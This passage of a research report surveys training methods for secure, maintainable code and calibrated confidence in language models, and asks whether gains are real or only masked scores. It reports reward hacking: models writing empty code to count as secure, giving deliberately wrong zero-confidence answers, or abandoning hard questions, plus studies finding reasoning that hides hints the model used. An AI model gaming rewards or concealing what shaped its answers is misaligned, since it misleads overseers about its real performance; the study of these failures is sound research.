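Another possibility, suggested by Veracode, is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on security exercises, such as competitions to break into software. Veracode notes that most other AI companies had put less public emphasis on such skills and often trained their models to refuse questions about attacks. A model that has learned to exploit a weakness may be better at recognising it in its own code. The improvement would then still be spillover, but from security training rather than general coding training.

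GPT-5's unusual progress on HTTP response splitting, which other companies' models almost never prevented, suggests some training related to security. But prevention of log injection, which needs nearly the same repair, hardly improved on CWEval, and that would be odd if OpenAI had worked through a list of common weaknesses. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the whole jump, because Veracode published its first results only weeks before GPT-5 came out. Training related to security is the most likely cause, but only OpenAI knows whether that training was meant to make code more secure.

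### Clear solutions and faithful reasoning

Rewarding models only for correct answers can also make their solutions less legible, meaning harder for a reader to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, where they trained models to solve school mathematics problems. A muddled solution with the right answer earns the same reward as a clear one, so the reward does nothing to keep solutions readable.

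A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to questions and checking whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. The rate was often below 20%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct outcomes made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off well short of full disclosure. Training may have produced the early gain by teaching the model to rely on its written reasoning for difficult problems. But a model can earn the reward without mentioning everything that influenced its answer, and when training led models to exploit hints more often, they did not become more likely to mention them.

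The effect of size on faithfulness is harder to measure. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) reports that reasoning became less faithful in larger Llama 2 models. The test counts reasoning as unfaithful if the model gives the same answer without it. A larger model can solve more problems without written reasoning, so, as the paper's title suggests, it may score worse because it is more capable.

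## Can training make models write secure and maintainable code?

Training can make models write more secure code, but the improvement is usually modest when the code also has to work. In the most detailed recent experiment on coding agents, training nearly doubled the rate of secure, working solutions on one benchmark and hardly changed it on another. Training for maintainability reduces warnings from code analysers, but there is little evidence so far that people find the code better.

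### From security fixes to security rewards

Early methods taught models to imitate security fixes. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, introduced SVEN, which trains a prefix, a short sequence of numbers that the model processes before the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. They collected about 1,600 programs from before and after real security fixes. They trained the prefix to favour the secure version on the lines that a fix had changed, and penalised any departure from the original model's predictions on the other lines to preserve the model's general programming ability.

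A model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote secure code 59% of the time without a prefix and 92% of the time with one trained to favour secure versions of code. A prefix trained to favour insecure versions lowered the rate to 37%. Each prefix is only about a thousandth of the size of the model, so its main effect was probably to change which existing coding patterns the model used, rather than to teach it new ones.

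He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, developed SafeCoder, which adjusts the model itself. One of its training examples creates an encryption key, which should be 2,048 bits long and not 1,024. Training ignores the code that the two versions share and minimises

−log P(2048) − log(1 − P(1024))

If the model gives 2048 a probability of 30% and 1024 a probability of 60%, the loss is 1.20 + 0.92 = 2.12. If those probabilities are 80% and 10%, the loss is 0.33. The researchers mixed these examples with a much larger set of ordinary instructions so that the model would keep its other skills. The rate of secure code rose from about 60% to about 90%.

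Both studies judged security by static analysis and measured functionality on separate problems, so neither showed how often the same program was both secure and working. Later tests that measured this showed that SafeCoder could lower the rate.

In newer methods, the model writes its own programs and is rewarded for the good ones. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) first trained a model to reason from written security rules, then applied reinforcement learning. On security tasks, a program earned a reward of 1 if Amazon's analyser CodeGuru found no significant weakness, and 0 otherwise. Separate tasks rewarded passing functional tests.

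Liu and colleagues found that their model soon learned that writing no code always counted as secure. They therefore gave the full reward only to answers that contained code. A refusal earned 0.8, because the model also had to turn down requests for malicious programs. On CodeLMSec, which uses static analysis, training raised the share of secure code written by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 40% to 98%. On the Python part of CWEval, which also checks that the program works, the model's score rose only from 48% to 52%.

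### Rewarding security without functional tests

SecCoderX replaces the analyser with a second language model. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect vulnerabilities and specified which weakness it should check for in each program. The model is faster than many analysers and can assess code that does not compile, but it is unreliable. Across four benchmarks, about 41% of the programs it flagged were not vulnerable, and it missed about 19% of the vulnerable programs.

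The researchers generated 24,000 programming tasks likely to provoke vulnerabilities, but writing functional tests for them all would have cost too much. They rewarded programs for resembling what the model wrote before training:

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

Security is 2 if the detector finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. Length is 1 if the program has roughly as many lines as the original, and falls to −2 if the program is far shorter or longer. Similarity compares the program's structure with the original's on a scale from 0 to 1. Format is 1 if the answer marks its code correctly. The table assumes a similarity of 0.8 for the complete programs and 0 for the empty one.

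| Program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Secure, similar length | 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6 |
| Insecure, similar length | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Empty, so no vulnerability | 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 = −3 |

This closes PurpCode's loophole, because an empty program now scores worse than an insecure one. But the reward is computed without running the code, so a program that looks like the original but doesn't work can still score well.

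Wu, Du and colleagues report that SecCoderX raised the rate of secure, working code by about 10% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average over two benchmarks rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. On CWEval alone, which runs the programs, Qwen's rate rose by 1.4 points and CodeLlama's fell slightly. Performance on ordinary coding problems mostly held up, an improvement on SafeCoder. It is less clear that the structural comparison was responsible. Removing it lowered functionality by 5.6 points but improved security, and the combined score rose by half a point.

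A security reward also has to vary between programs, or the model learns nothing from it. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives functional tests a weight of 0.6 and the analyser Bandit a weight of 0.4. In its pilot evaluation, Bandit found nothing wrong with any program, so every program would have received the same 0.4 for security.

### What secure agents do differently

These methods mostly train models to write a piece of code in one go. Wang, Peng and colleagues (September 2026) developed SecureVibe, a training method for agents that work on whole projects. They began by asking what distinguishes an agent that writes secure solutions from one that doesn't.

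Researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol and the much smaller Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes, a benchmark of features that developers had once implemented insecurely. They then checked the records of each run for whether the model planned for a security risk, wrote a protection against it and tested that protection. On tasks where both models produced working code, Qwen was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan or test for the relevant risk.

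Solutions were more likely to pass the security test when the agent's security work addressed the actual vulnerability. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's 166 working solutions, passing had a correlation of 0.29 with planning for that vulnerability and 0.47 with writing a relevant protection, but −0.19 with security testing of any kind. An agent can evidently spend effort on security and still miss the vulnerability, though the negative correlation may also arise because difficult tasks prompt more testing.

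The correlation for writing protections is unsurprising, because the security test checks for much the same protection. GPT-5.6 Sol also labelled the behaviour, including its own. The comparison is therefore a reasonable basis for designing a training method, but weak evidence that more planning makes code more secure.

### Four training tasks

Wang and colleagues turned these behaviours into four kinds of exercise:

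- **Ordinary coding:** implement a feature from a description that doesn't name its vulnerability.
- **Security-focused coding:** implement it after being told which weakness to avoid.
- **Security planning:** read the description and pick the relevant weaknesses from a list.
- **Security testing:** write a test that the secure version passes and the vulnerable version fails.

A larger model, MiniMax M2.7, attempted each exercise 20 times. The researchers kept only its successes, which for coding meant solutions that passed both functional and security tests. They then trained Qwen to imitate 1,648 of these examples, of which only 205 were about planning or testing. When Qwen was trained on about the same number of examples but all of them were coding, it wrote less secure code on both of the benchmarks used for training.

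### Why rare success gives little to learn from

After the imitation stage, Wang and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a reward based on both functionality and security. An attempt earned 1 if it worked and was secure, 0.5 if it worked but was insecure, −0.5 if it failed the functional tests, and less than −0.5 if it produced no usable patch.

The strength of that preference depends on the other attempts at the same task. Training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt according to its advantage:

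advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The table shows the advantages for some possible groups of eight attempts.

| Group | Failing | Working but insecure | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 failing, 4 insecure | −1.00 | +1.00 | none |
| 4 failing, 3 insecure, 1 secure | −0.96 | +0.75 | +1.61 |
| 7 insecure, 1 secure | none | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 8 insecure | none | 0 | none |

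When none of the eight attempts is secure, training can only encourage the insecure programs that work. If all eight work but are insecure, training discards the group. When one attempt is secure, training still encourages working but insecure programs if many other attempts fail. It discourages them only when most attempts work and at least one is secure.

About 30% of attempts during training earned the full reward on AutoBaxBench, where agents build web applications from scratch, compared with only about 15% on PatchEval-Gen, where they add features to existing projects. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a group of eight attempts would contain no secure solution 6% of the time on AutoBaxBench and 27% on PatchEval-Gen. The true shares must be higher because successes cluster on the easier tasks. For unsafe file uploads, the researchers found no successful attempts during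 training, so there was nothing for the reward to reinforce.

### Learning from a teacher with hints

Because the model rarely succeeded, Wang and colleagues used the same model as both student and teacher. The student attempts a task from the ordinary description. The teacher receives the student's text and hints about the vulnerability, and training moves the student's probability for each next fragment of text towards the teacher's.

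In the YAML settings import described earlier, a student that has just written `new Yaml(` might be about to close the bracket and create an unsafe parser. A teacher with the information that an uploaded file could create arbitrary objects would give more probability than the student to restricting the parser. The student can learn from this difference even if none of its attempts would have passed the security test. This version also keeps the graded reward, so the teacher supplements reinforcement learning.

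Hints that only named the type of weakness barely helped, while hints that described specific attack inputs and the correct response helped more. Yan and colleagues likewise found that hints work better when they explain how a weakness could arise in the task and how to avoid it. Writing such hints for training requires detailed prior knowledge of each vulnerability. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to the security tests when it wrote the hints for SecureVibe.

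### What SecureVibe achieved

The table shows the results for Qwen 3.5 35B, averaged over three runs. The last two versions started from the model trained on all four exercises.

| Training | PatchEval-Gen: working | PatchEval-Gen: working and secure | AutoBaxBench: working | AutoBaxBench: working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 13.3% | 33.7% | 18.5% |
| Imitating secure solutions only | 62.0% | 9.3% | 48.1% | 27.9% |
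| Imitating all four exercises | 62.0% | 12.7% | 47.7% | 32.2% |
| Adding the graded reward | 60.7% | 14.0% | 51.0% | 33.9% |
| Adding the teacher with hints | 60.0% | 15.3% | 46.8% | 32.9% |

Training only on secure solutions made the model's code less secure on PatchEval-Gen. More of its programs worked, but the share of working programs that were insecure rose from 77% to 85%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to copy how the examples implemented features without learning to notice the risks. The drop in security amounts to four tasks out of 100, so chance may have contributed. The same training improved security on AutoBaxBench.

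Even the best version gained only two points on PatchEval-Gen. The improvement was much larger on AutoBaxBench, and most of it came from imitation. The share of working programs that were insecure on that benchmark fell from 45% to 32% after the four exercises, and to 30% with the teacher.

Wang and colleagues describe these test tasks as held out, but they report training with the same numbers of tasks, 100 and 420, in the two later methods. If these were the same tasks, the results in the last two rows partly reflect training on the test tasks. Results on two other benchmarks are better evidence that the training generalises. On one of them, BaxBench, the rate of secure, working code rose by up to 6.9 points.

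The researchers examined 78 SusVibes tasks involving types of weakness absent from the training data. The untrained model wrote working code for 16 of them, and 6 of those solutions were secure. With the teacher's help, it wrote working code for 30, and 15 of those were secure. The share of tasks with working, secure solutions therefore rose by the reported 11.5 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the number of working, insecure solutions also rose, from 10 to 15. Much of the gain came from better programming, although the insecure share of working solutions fell from 63% to 50%.

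Training also improved performance on SWE-bench Verified, which is unrelated to security. The score rose from 60.9% to 65.0% after the imitation stage, and was slightly below 65.0% after either of the later methods. So learning about security did not make Qwen worse at ordinary programming. The security content may not have caused the improvement, however, because the examples came from MiniMax, which is better at programming, and the experiment had no comparison in which Qwen imitated MiniMax on tasks unrelated to security.

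The version of the model trained with reinforcement learning did best on BaxBench, the teacher version did best on SusVibes, and the version trained only by imitation did best on SWE-bench Verified. A developer would have to choose among them based on how often the model already succeeds.

### Does training make code more maintainable?

Researchers have paid less attention to maintainability. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, 130 aimed to improve readability or maintainability, compared with 182 for security and 335 for speed or other kinds of efficiency. Kadam also tested ten techniques on the same models, including three ways of training Google's Gemma 4:

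- imitating solutions that passed the tests and drew no warnings from code analysers
- preference training in favour of passing solutions with fewer warnings
- reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the tests and drawing no warnings

Each trained model wrote four programs per task, and a ranking rule chose one that passed the visible tests with few warnings. The fair comparison is with the untrained model under the same rule, labelled "best of four" in the table below, which gives results for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Claude Opus 5.5 scored quality from 1 to 5.

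| Method | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Quality score | HumanEval+ | Recent contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 26.5 | 3.74 | 96.1% | 27.7% |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 94.0% | 29.1% |
| Revising after analyser warnings | 10.2 | 3.94 | 86.1% | 28.5% |
| Imitation | 16.7 | 4.54 | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| Preference training | 15.1 | 4.51 | 85.5% | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.9 | 4.51 | 88.3% | 28.1% |

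Reinforcement learning cut the number of issues by a third compared with best of four, but the quality score stayed about the same and human raters didn't see a clear difference. The issue count depends partly on the analysers that supplied the reward, so it is the measure most likely to improve. Having the model revise its code after each warning removed even more issues but produced a lower quality score than best of four on all four models tested.

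The measured loss of correctness depends on the test. All three trained versions of this model scored 8 to 11 points lower on HumanEval+ than a single attempt by the original, but their scores did not change significantly on contest problems published after the model's training. HumanEval+ problems have probably appeared in training data, and a model that starts at 96% has little room to improve, so the drop there may be a poor guide to performance on new problems. The contest results don't rule out a loss of up to about six points. A smaller Gemma 4 model didn't lose correctness on HumanEval+ after reinforcement learning.

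Techniques that required no training mostly failed to beat best of four. With a single attempt, a general instruction to write good code increased maintainability issues in all four models' code. Orlanski and colleagues' more specific list of bad habits had reduced erosion, which suggests the details of the instruction matter.

Using a more capable model helped about as much as most of these techniques. Across thirteen current models, Kadam found that those that solved more contest problems had fewer maintainability issues, with a correlation of −0.96. Three of the models were much weaker than the rest, which may make the relationship look stronger than it is among leading models. Kadam also compared models at one point in time, so the result doesn't contradict the uneven progress between releases on SlopCodeBench.

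### Why maintainability is harder to reward

A security test can check whether an attack works. Maintainability is harder to test because it depends on changes that nobody has asked for yet, and a program that is easy to extend in one way may be hard to extend in another. Rewards therefore use proxies for maintainability, each with its own problems.

Code analysers are the cheapest substitute. Yao and colleagues measured maintainability with a type checker, which catches errors such as passing text to a function that takes a number. Such errors matter, but a program can be free of them and still be tangled. When Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone, the model wrote empty programs or comments. Kadam cites another study in which nearly empty output received a perfect score on the Maintainability Index, a standard formula based on length and complexity. Requiring programs to pass functional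 tests rules out such answers, but it doesn't make the quality measure more accurate.

A language model acting as a reviewer can consider names, structure and clarity, which a formula misses. Its reliability varies widely. In Kadam's experiment, Claude's scores agreed fairly well with human ratings. In a study that Kadam cites, models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. Other studies found that renaming variables or adding comments can change a model's verdict. A model trained on these verdicts could learn to make such changes to earn reward, whether or not they help anyone.

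Human reviewers are closer to the real goal, but they are slow and, as METR's study showed, their decisions vary greatly. A developer could average several reviewers' opinions of each program, but reinforcement learning needs judgments on thousands of programs.

The most direct reward would be based on whether an agent succeeds in making a later change to each program. Suppose an agent succeeds 55% of the time starting from one version and 45% starting from another. With 100 attempts from each version, the measured difference of 10 points would have a standard error of about 7 points. Amazon's coding stage compared 64 programs for each problem, so 100 attempts per program would mean 6,400 additional attempts per problem, and the reward would reflect only one possible change.

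## Can training make models report their confidence accurately?

Training can make small models report their confidence much more accurately, usually with little loss of correct answers. The training rewards correct answers and penalizes misjudged confidence. The penalty does not work alone, because a model can get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Even with a well-designed reward, models' stated confidence remains noticeably inaccurate on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

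### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to answer a question, discuss how the answer might be wrong and then state a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward was

correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer.

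| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. The average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, which earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If its best answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20. Switching to an answer with a 30% chance would earn at most 0.09.

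This reward is closely related to the error penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, which grows with t, the confidence required to answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of the connection in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Suppose an examiner picks t at random after the model has stated its confidence, and counts the answer only if that confidence exceeds t. If the examiner picks low thresholds more often than high ones, in proportion to 1 − t, the average score is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. Because the model doesn't know t when it states its confidence, it gets the best average score by reporting that confidence honestly.

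### Why rewarding calibration alone fails

Without the correctness term, the reward is −(confidence − correctness)². An honest attempt with a 60% chance of success, reported with 60% confidence, then earns −0.24 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns the maximum of 0, which only a right answer with complete certainty can match.

Damani and colleagues applied this reward to a model they had already trained to answer accurately. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy and calibration error both fell to zero.

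Tan and colleagues compared a wider range of rewards on three models with up to 4 billion parameters. The table shows the main rewards, with results for Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics problems from the BigMath collection. ECE is the expected calibration error, q is the stated confidence and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Reward | If right | If wrong | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 1 | 0 | 67.4% | 0.32 |
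| Log Loss | ln q | ln(1 − q) | 0.01% | 0.005 |
| Brier Score | −(1 − q)² | −q² | 0.01% | 0.005 |
| Brier-1 | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 66.8% | 0.02 |
| Brier-2 | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | 67.1% | 0.04 |
| Log-1 | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | 63.4% | 0.08 |
| Brier-log Hybrid | q | q + ln(1 − q) | 66.8% | 0.05 |

Log Loss and Brier Score, which are pure scoring rules with no bonus for a correct answer, produced the best-calibrated models in the table but also the least useful ones. The other rewards, including Damani and colleagues' Brier-1, kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training, and Brier-1 cut the calibration error from 0.32 to 0.02.

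The same collapse occurred with Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath-103K, a harder dataset. Accuracy was about 0.1% with Log Loss and 0.6% with Brier Score, compared with 70% for Brier-1, which also reduced calibration error from 0.53 before training to 0.07. Correctness-only training is a poor comparison here because more than half of that model's outputs were badly formatted.

### How large the bonus for a right answer must be

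Adding a bonus for correctness helps only if it outweighs the calibration penalty. Under Brier-2, which doubles that penalty, an honest attempt scores p(2p − 1) on average, where p is the chance of being correct. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model scores higher on those questions by giving up. Under Log-1, the same happens when p is below about 65%.

Tan and colleagues found models doing this on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two documents. They removed one or both of the relevant documents from some questions, so the model had to rely more on memory. The table shows Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy.

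| Reward | Both documents | One document | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier-1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With Brier-2, the model lost about half of its correct answers on the hardest questions but only a sixth on the easiest. In eight attempts at one question, it answered "Hog" twice, with 60% and 70% confidence, and gave up six times with replies such as "Unknown" and zero confidence. A developer could easily miss this, because the model's overall accuracy of 28.6% was slightly higher than before reinforcement learning. Only the comparison with Correctness-only shows that it could have reached 42%.

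Models don't always exploit the loophole. Qwen 3 4B reached 79% on DeepMath-103K with Log-1 and showed no sign of doing so. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with a reward like Log-1, and its accuracy was less than 3 points lower than with their own reward. Accuracy collapsed only on an artificial task of predicting random draws, where the model could rarely be confident.

Removing the incentive to answer wrongly doesn't guarantee good results either. With the Brier-log Hybrid, which has no such incentive, Qwen 2.5 3B reached only 26% on DeepMath-103K, compared with 42% for Correctness-only and 41% for Brier-1. One difference between the Hybrid and Brier-1 is how they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, Brier-1 deducts 0.04 whether the model states 50% or 90%, while the Hybrid deducts about 0.05 for stating 50% and 0.13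 for stating 90%.

Tan and colleagues designed two adjustable families of rewards, Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, to vary this balance. Both reward models most for reporting their confidence honestly, but the first is more lenient towards overstatement and the second towards understatement. Models trained with Underconfidence-k were generally less overconfident, but in some experiments they were also less accurate. The researchers suggest that heavy penalties for overconfidence initially favour hesitant answers, which are less often right, so the model has fewer correct answers to learn from.

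### What the combined reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, again with some of the relevant text removed. They tested it on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. For comparison, they trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers of the model trained only for correctness.

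| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. On unfamiliar questions, training for correctness alone made calibration worse than before any reinforcement learning, while the combined reward halved the error to 0.21, which is still an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and success. The separate judge did almost as well, but it requires training and running a second large model.

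A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. Training for correctness alone gave a calibration error of 0.26 on mathematics and 0.49 on unfamiliar datasets, and the combined reward reduced these to 0.10 and 0.25. Accuracy was nearly the same on mathematics, but on the unfamiliar datasets it was 50.9% with the combined reward, compared with 52.5% for correctness alone.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is informative, so Damani and colleagues also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. For the model trained with the combined reward, a randomly chosen right answer on HotpotQA had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time. The model trained only for correctness scored 50%, the same as chance, because it stated at least 90% confidence in almost every answer. The combined reward therefore made confidence somewhat more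 informative about individual questions, but a user who relied on it would still often trust the wrong answer.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to discuss its uncertainty. Adding that discussion to the model trained only for correctness reduced its HotpotQA calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the model trained with the combined reward raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09 but cut response length by more than half. A developer who needs short outputs could therefore skip the discussion and keep most of the benefit.

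The results also depend on the model. Compared with training for correctness, the combined reward lowered the HotpotQA calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2 7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3 8B. Accuracy differed by no more than a point in either case. All of these models are far smaller than current flagships, so the size of the benefit may differ in larger models.

Better confidence estimates can also improve accuracy. When Damani and colleagues generated several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, they got better results than with a majority vote. However, on unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence in competing answers often added up to more than 100%, even though only one could be right.

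### Rewarding "I don't know"

A simpler approach is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a score in between for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.5, the model scores best by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. This fixes the threshold during training, whereas reporting a numerical confidence lets each user choose how much risk to accept.

Rewarding abstention can also discourage a model from attempting problems that it could learn to solve. Suppose it has a 10% chance of solving a certain kind of problem. An attempt earns 0.1 on average and abstaining earns 0.5, so training makes attempts rarer. Fewer attempts mean fewer successes to reinforce, so the model may never improve. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, an attempt earns 0.01 on average and giving up earns 0, so trying is still slightly better.

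Damani and colleagues' own comparison shows little sign of this concern, which they raise about abstention rewards. They trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining and then told it to answer every HotpotQA question. Its accuracy was 62.1%, the same as with the combined reward. Its calibration error was much higher, at 0.31, which is unsurprising because it was never trained to give a numerical confidence.

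Stronger evidence comes from Tan and colleagues' results with the Brier-2 reward, which also makes giving up worthwhile below 50%. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5 3B could solve about 16% of the DeepMath-103K problems. Training for correctness raised this to 42%, but training with Brier-2 lowered it to 0.02%, probably because the model gave up before it could learn to solve more problems. On BigMath, Brier-2 raised accuracy from 25% to 67%, so a low starting point doesn't always lead to collapse.

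The combined reward can also preserve abstention without rewarding it directly. When both relevant documents were missing, Qwen 3 4B abstained on 27% of HotpotQA questions before training, 6% after Correctness-only training and 25% after Brier-1 training. A guess with a 10% chance of being correct receives, on average, ten times as much reward under Correctness-only as under Brier-1, which may explain why guessing increased less with Brier-1. However, the Gemma 4 model's abstention rate on these questions fell from 42% before training to 3% after Brier-1 training.

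### Announcing the rewards in the prompt

Developers who can't retrain a model can describe the rewards in its prompt instead. The I-CALM prompt described earlier does this, and Zong and colleagues tested what each part of the prompt contributes. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on obscure factual questions.

| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% |
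| Full I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 26% |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% |

The full prompt reduced the error rate by making the model answer fewer questions, but hardly changed how many the model could answer correctly if forced to. Without the request for its confidence, the model abstained too often, answering only a quarter of the questions.

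A simpler method did slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini. When Zong and colleagues asked the model for its confidence and kept only the most confident 56% of its answers, 32% of those were wrong. I-CALM did better for Llama 3 8B, with an error rate of 52% compared with 57%, and the two methods almost tied for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

GPT-5 mini did not seem to calculate which choice would earn the most points. Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, while a right answer still earned 1 and abstaining 0.4. To maximise its score, the model should then have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but about 42% of its answers were wrong with either penalty. When abstaining earned 40 points, the model had no reason to answer anything, but it still answered about two thirds of the questions it would have got right. The stated payoffs therefore influence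 the model but do not set an exact threshold, so a developer has to find suitable values by trial and error.

### Why stated confidence is still imprecise

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) presents evidence that training mainly helps models express information they already have. The study used Damani and colleagues' reward, written in a different form. After training, the model stated low confidence in most of its remaining wrong answers, and wrong answers with more than 70% confidence became over ten times rarer. Changes inside the model suggested that it already had a signal of likely success after pretraining, and that the later training connected that signal more closely to the confidence it stated.

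That connection is still crude. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even models trained for calibration tend to use the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers. Damani and colleagues found that their model used the whole range from 0 to 1, but a model can do that and still often give right and wrong answers the same value.

The problem arises partly because the model writes its confidence as text. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers it happens to write, so the model learns little about values it rarely tries. In an extreme case, Tan and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 3B settled on a confidence of 10 out of 100 in a few training runs while describing its answers as almost certain. It had probably treated the scale as running from 0 to 10, and the lower number happened to earn more reward than its earlier, overconfident ones. This behavior mostly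 disappeared when they repeated the runs.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a stage of training on examples before reinforcement learning. This improved calibration for five different methods across 16 benchmarks without reducing accuracy.
- *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reads the confidence from the model in a form that training can adjust directly, instead of waiting for the model to write a better number.
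- *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that a model may state different confidences for answers that mean the same thing. It drops the stated number and rewards agreement among the model's correct answers and disagreement among its wrong ones, so that agreement itself becomes a measure of confidence.
- *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning, before it reaches an answer.

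All of these methods require a way to check whether each training answer is right, which is harder for some qualities than for others. To train a model to estimate whether its code is secure, a developer would need a security test for every training task. If the tests missed some vulnerabilities, even a model perfectly calibrated to them would report the probability that its code passes, which is higher than the probability that the code is secure.

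## Does targeted training repair the quality or only improve its score?

Targeted training sometimes repairs the quality and sometimes only improves its score. When researchers retested several well-known methods for secure code, much of the apparent improvement came from programs that no longer worked or from flaws that a static analyser had missed. Other training has produced gains that held up on new kinds of tasks. None of these studies ran every check needed to tell a real improvement from a better score, so for most methods it is still uncertain how much of the gain is real.

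### Two explanations for a better score

Suppose that after training, a security grader passes more of a model's programs. Let s be the share of programs that both work and are secure, a the chance that the grader passes one of these, and b the chance that it passes any other program. The share that passes is then

score = a × s + b × (1 − s)

Under the repair hypothesis, s rose, so the model writes more secure, working programs. Under the masking hypothesis, b rose, so the model writes as many bad programs as before but the grader misses more of them. The missed programs may contain flaws that the grader has no rule for, or do so little that there is nothing to flag.

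The table shows invented figures for two graders that pass every secure, working program. Grader B misses different flaws than grader A does and always passes 20% of the other programs.

| | Working and secure | Other programs that grader A passes | Grader A's score | Grader B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 58% | 52% |
| After repair | 70% | 30% | 79% | 76% |
| After masking | 40% | 65% | 79% | 52% |

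A developer who used only grader A could not tell the two outcomes apart. But the hypotheses make different predictions:

- A repair should also improve results on weaknesses and projects outside the training data. Masking should help mainly on tasks like those used in training.
- Graders that played no part in training should confirm a repair, but show little or no improvement after masking.
- Rewording a request without changing its meaning should matter little after a repair. It could undo an improvement that depends on particular words.
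- Ordinary further training should leave most of a repair in place, but it could quickly remove a superficial change.

Disagreement between graders is more direct evidence of masking than poor transfer is, because masking means that one grader is making more mistakes. Poor transfer alone doesn't prove masking, because a repair can be real but narrow. For example, a model might learn to secure database queries properly but learn nothing about file uploads.

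### Does the improvement reach unseen tasks?

Some targeted training does repair the quality. SecureVibe's training helped with types of weakness absent from its training data. Damani and colleagues' training made models' stated confidence more accurate on unfamiliar questions, though the remaining error was much larger than on familiar ones.

PurpCode's results are less encouraging. It made a large gain on a benchmark graded by static analysis but gained only a few points on CWEval. The two benchmarks differ in both tasks and grading, so either could explain the gap.

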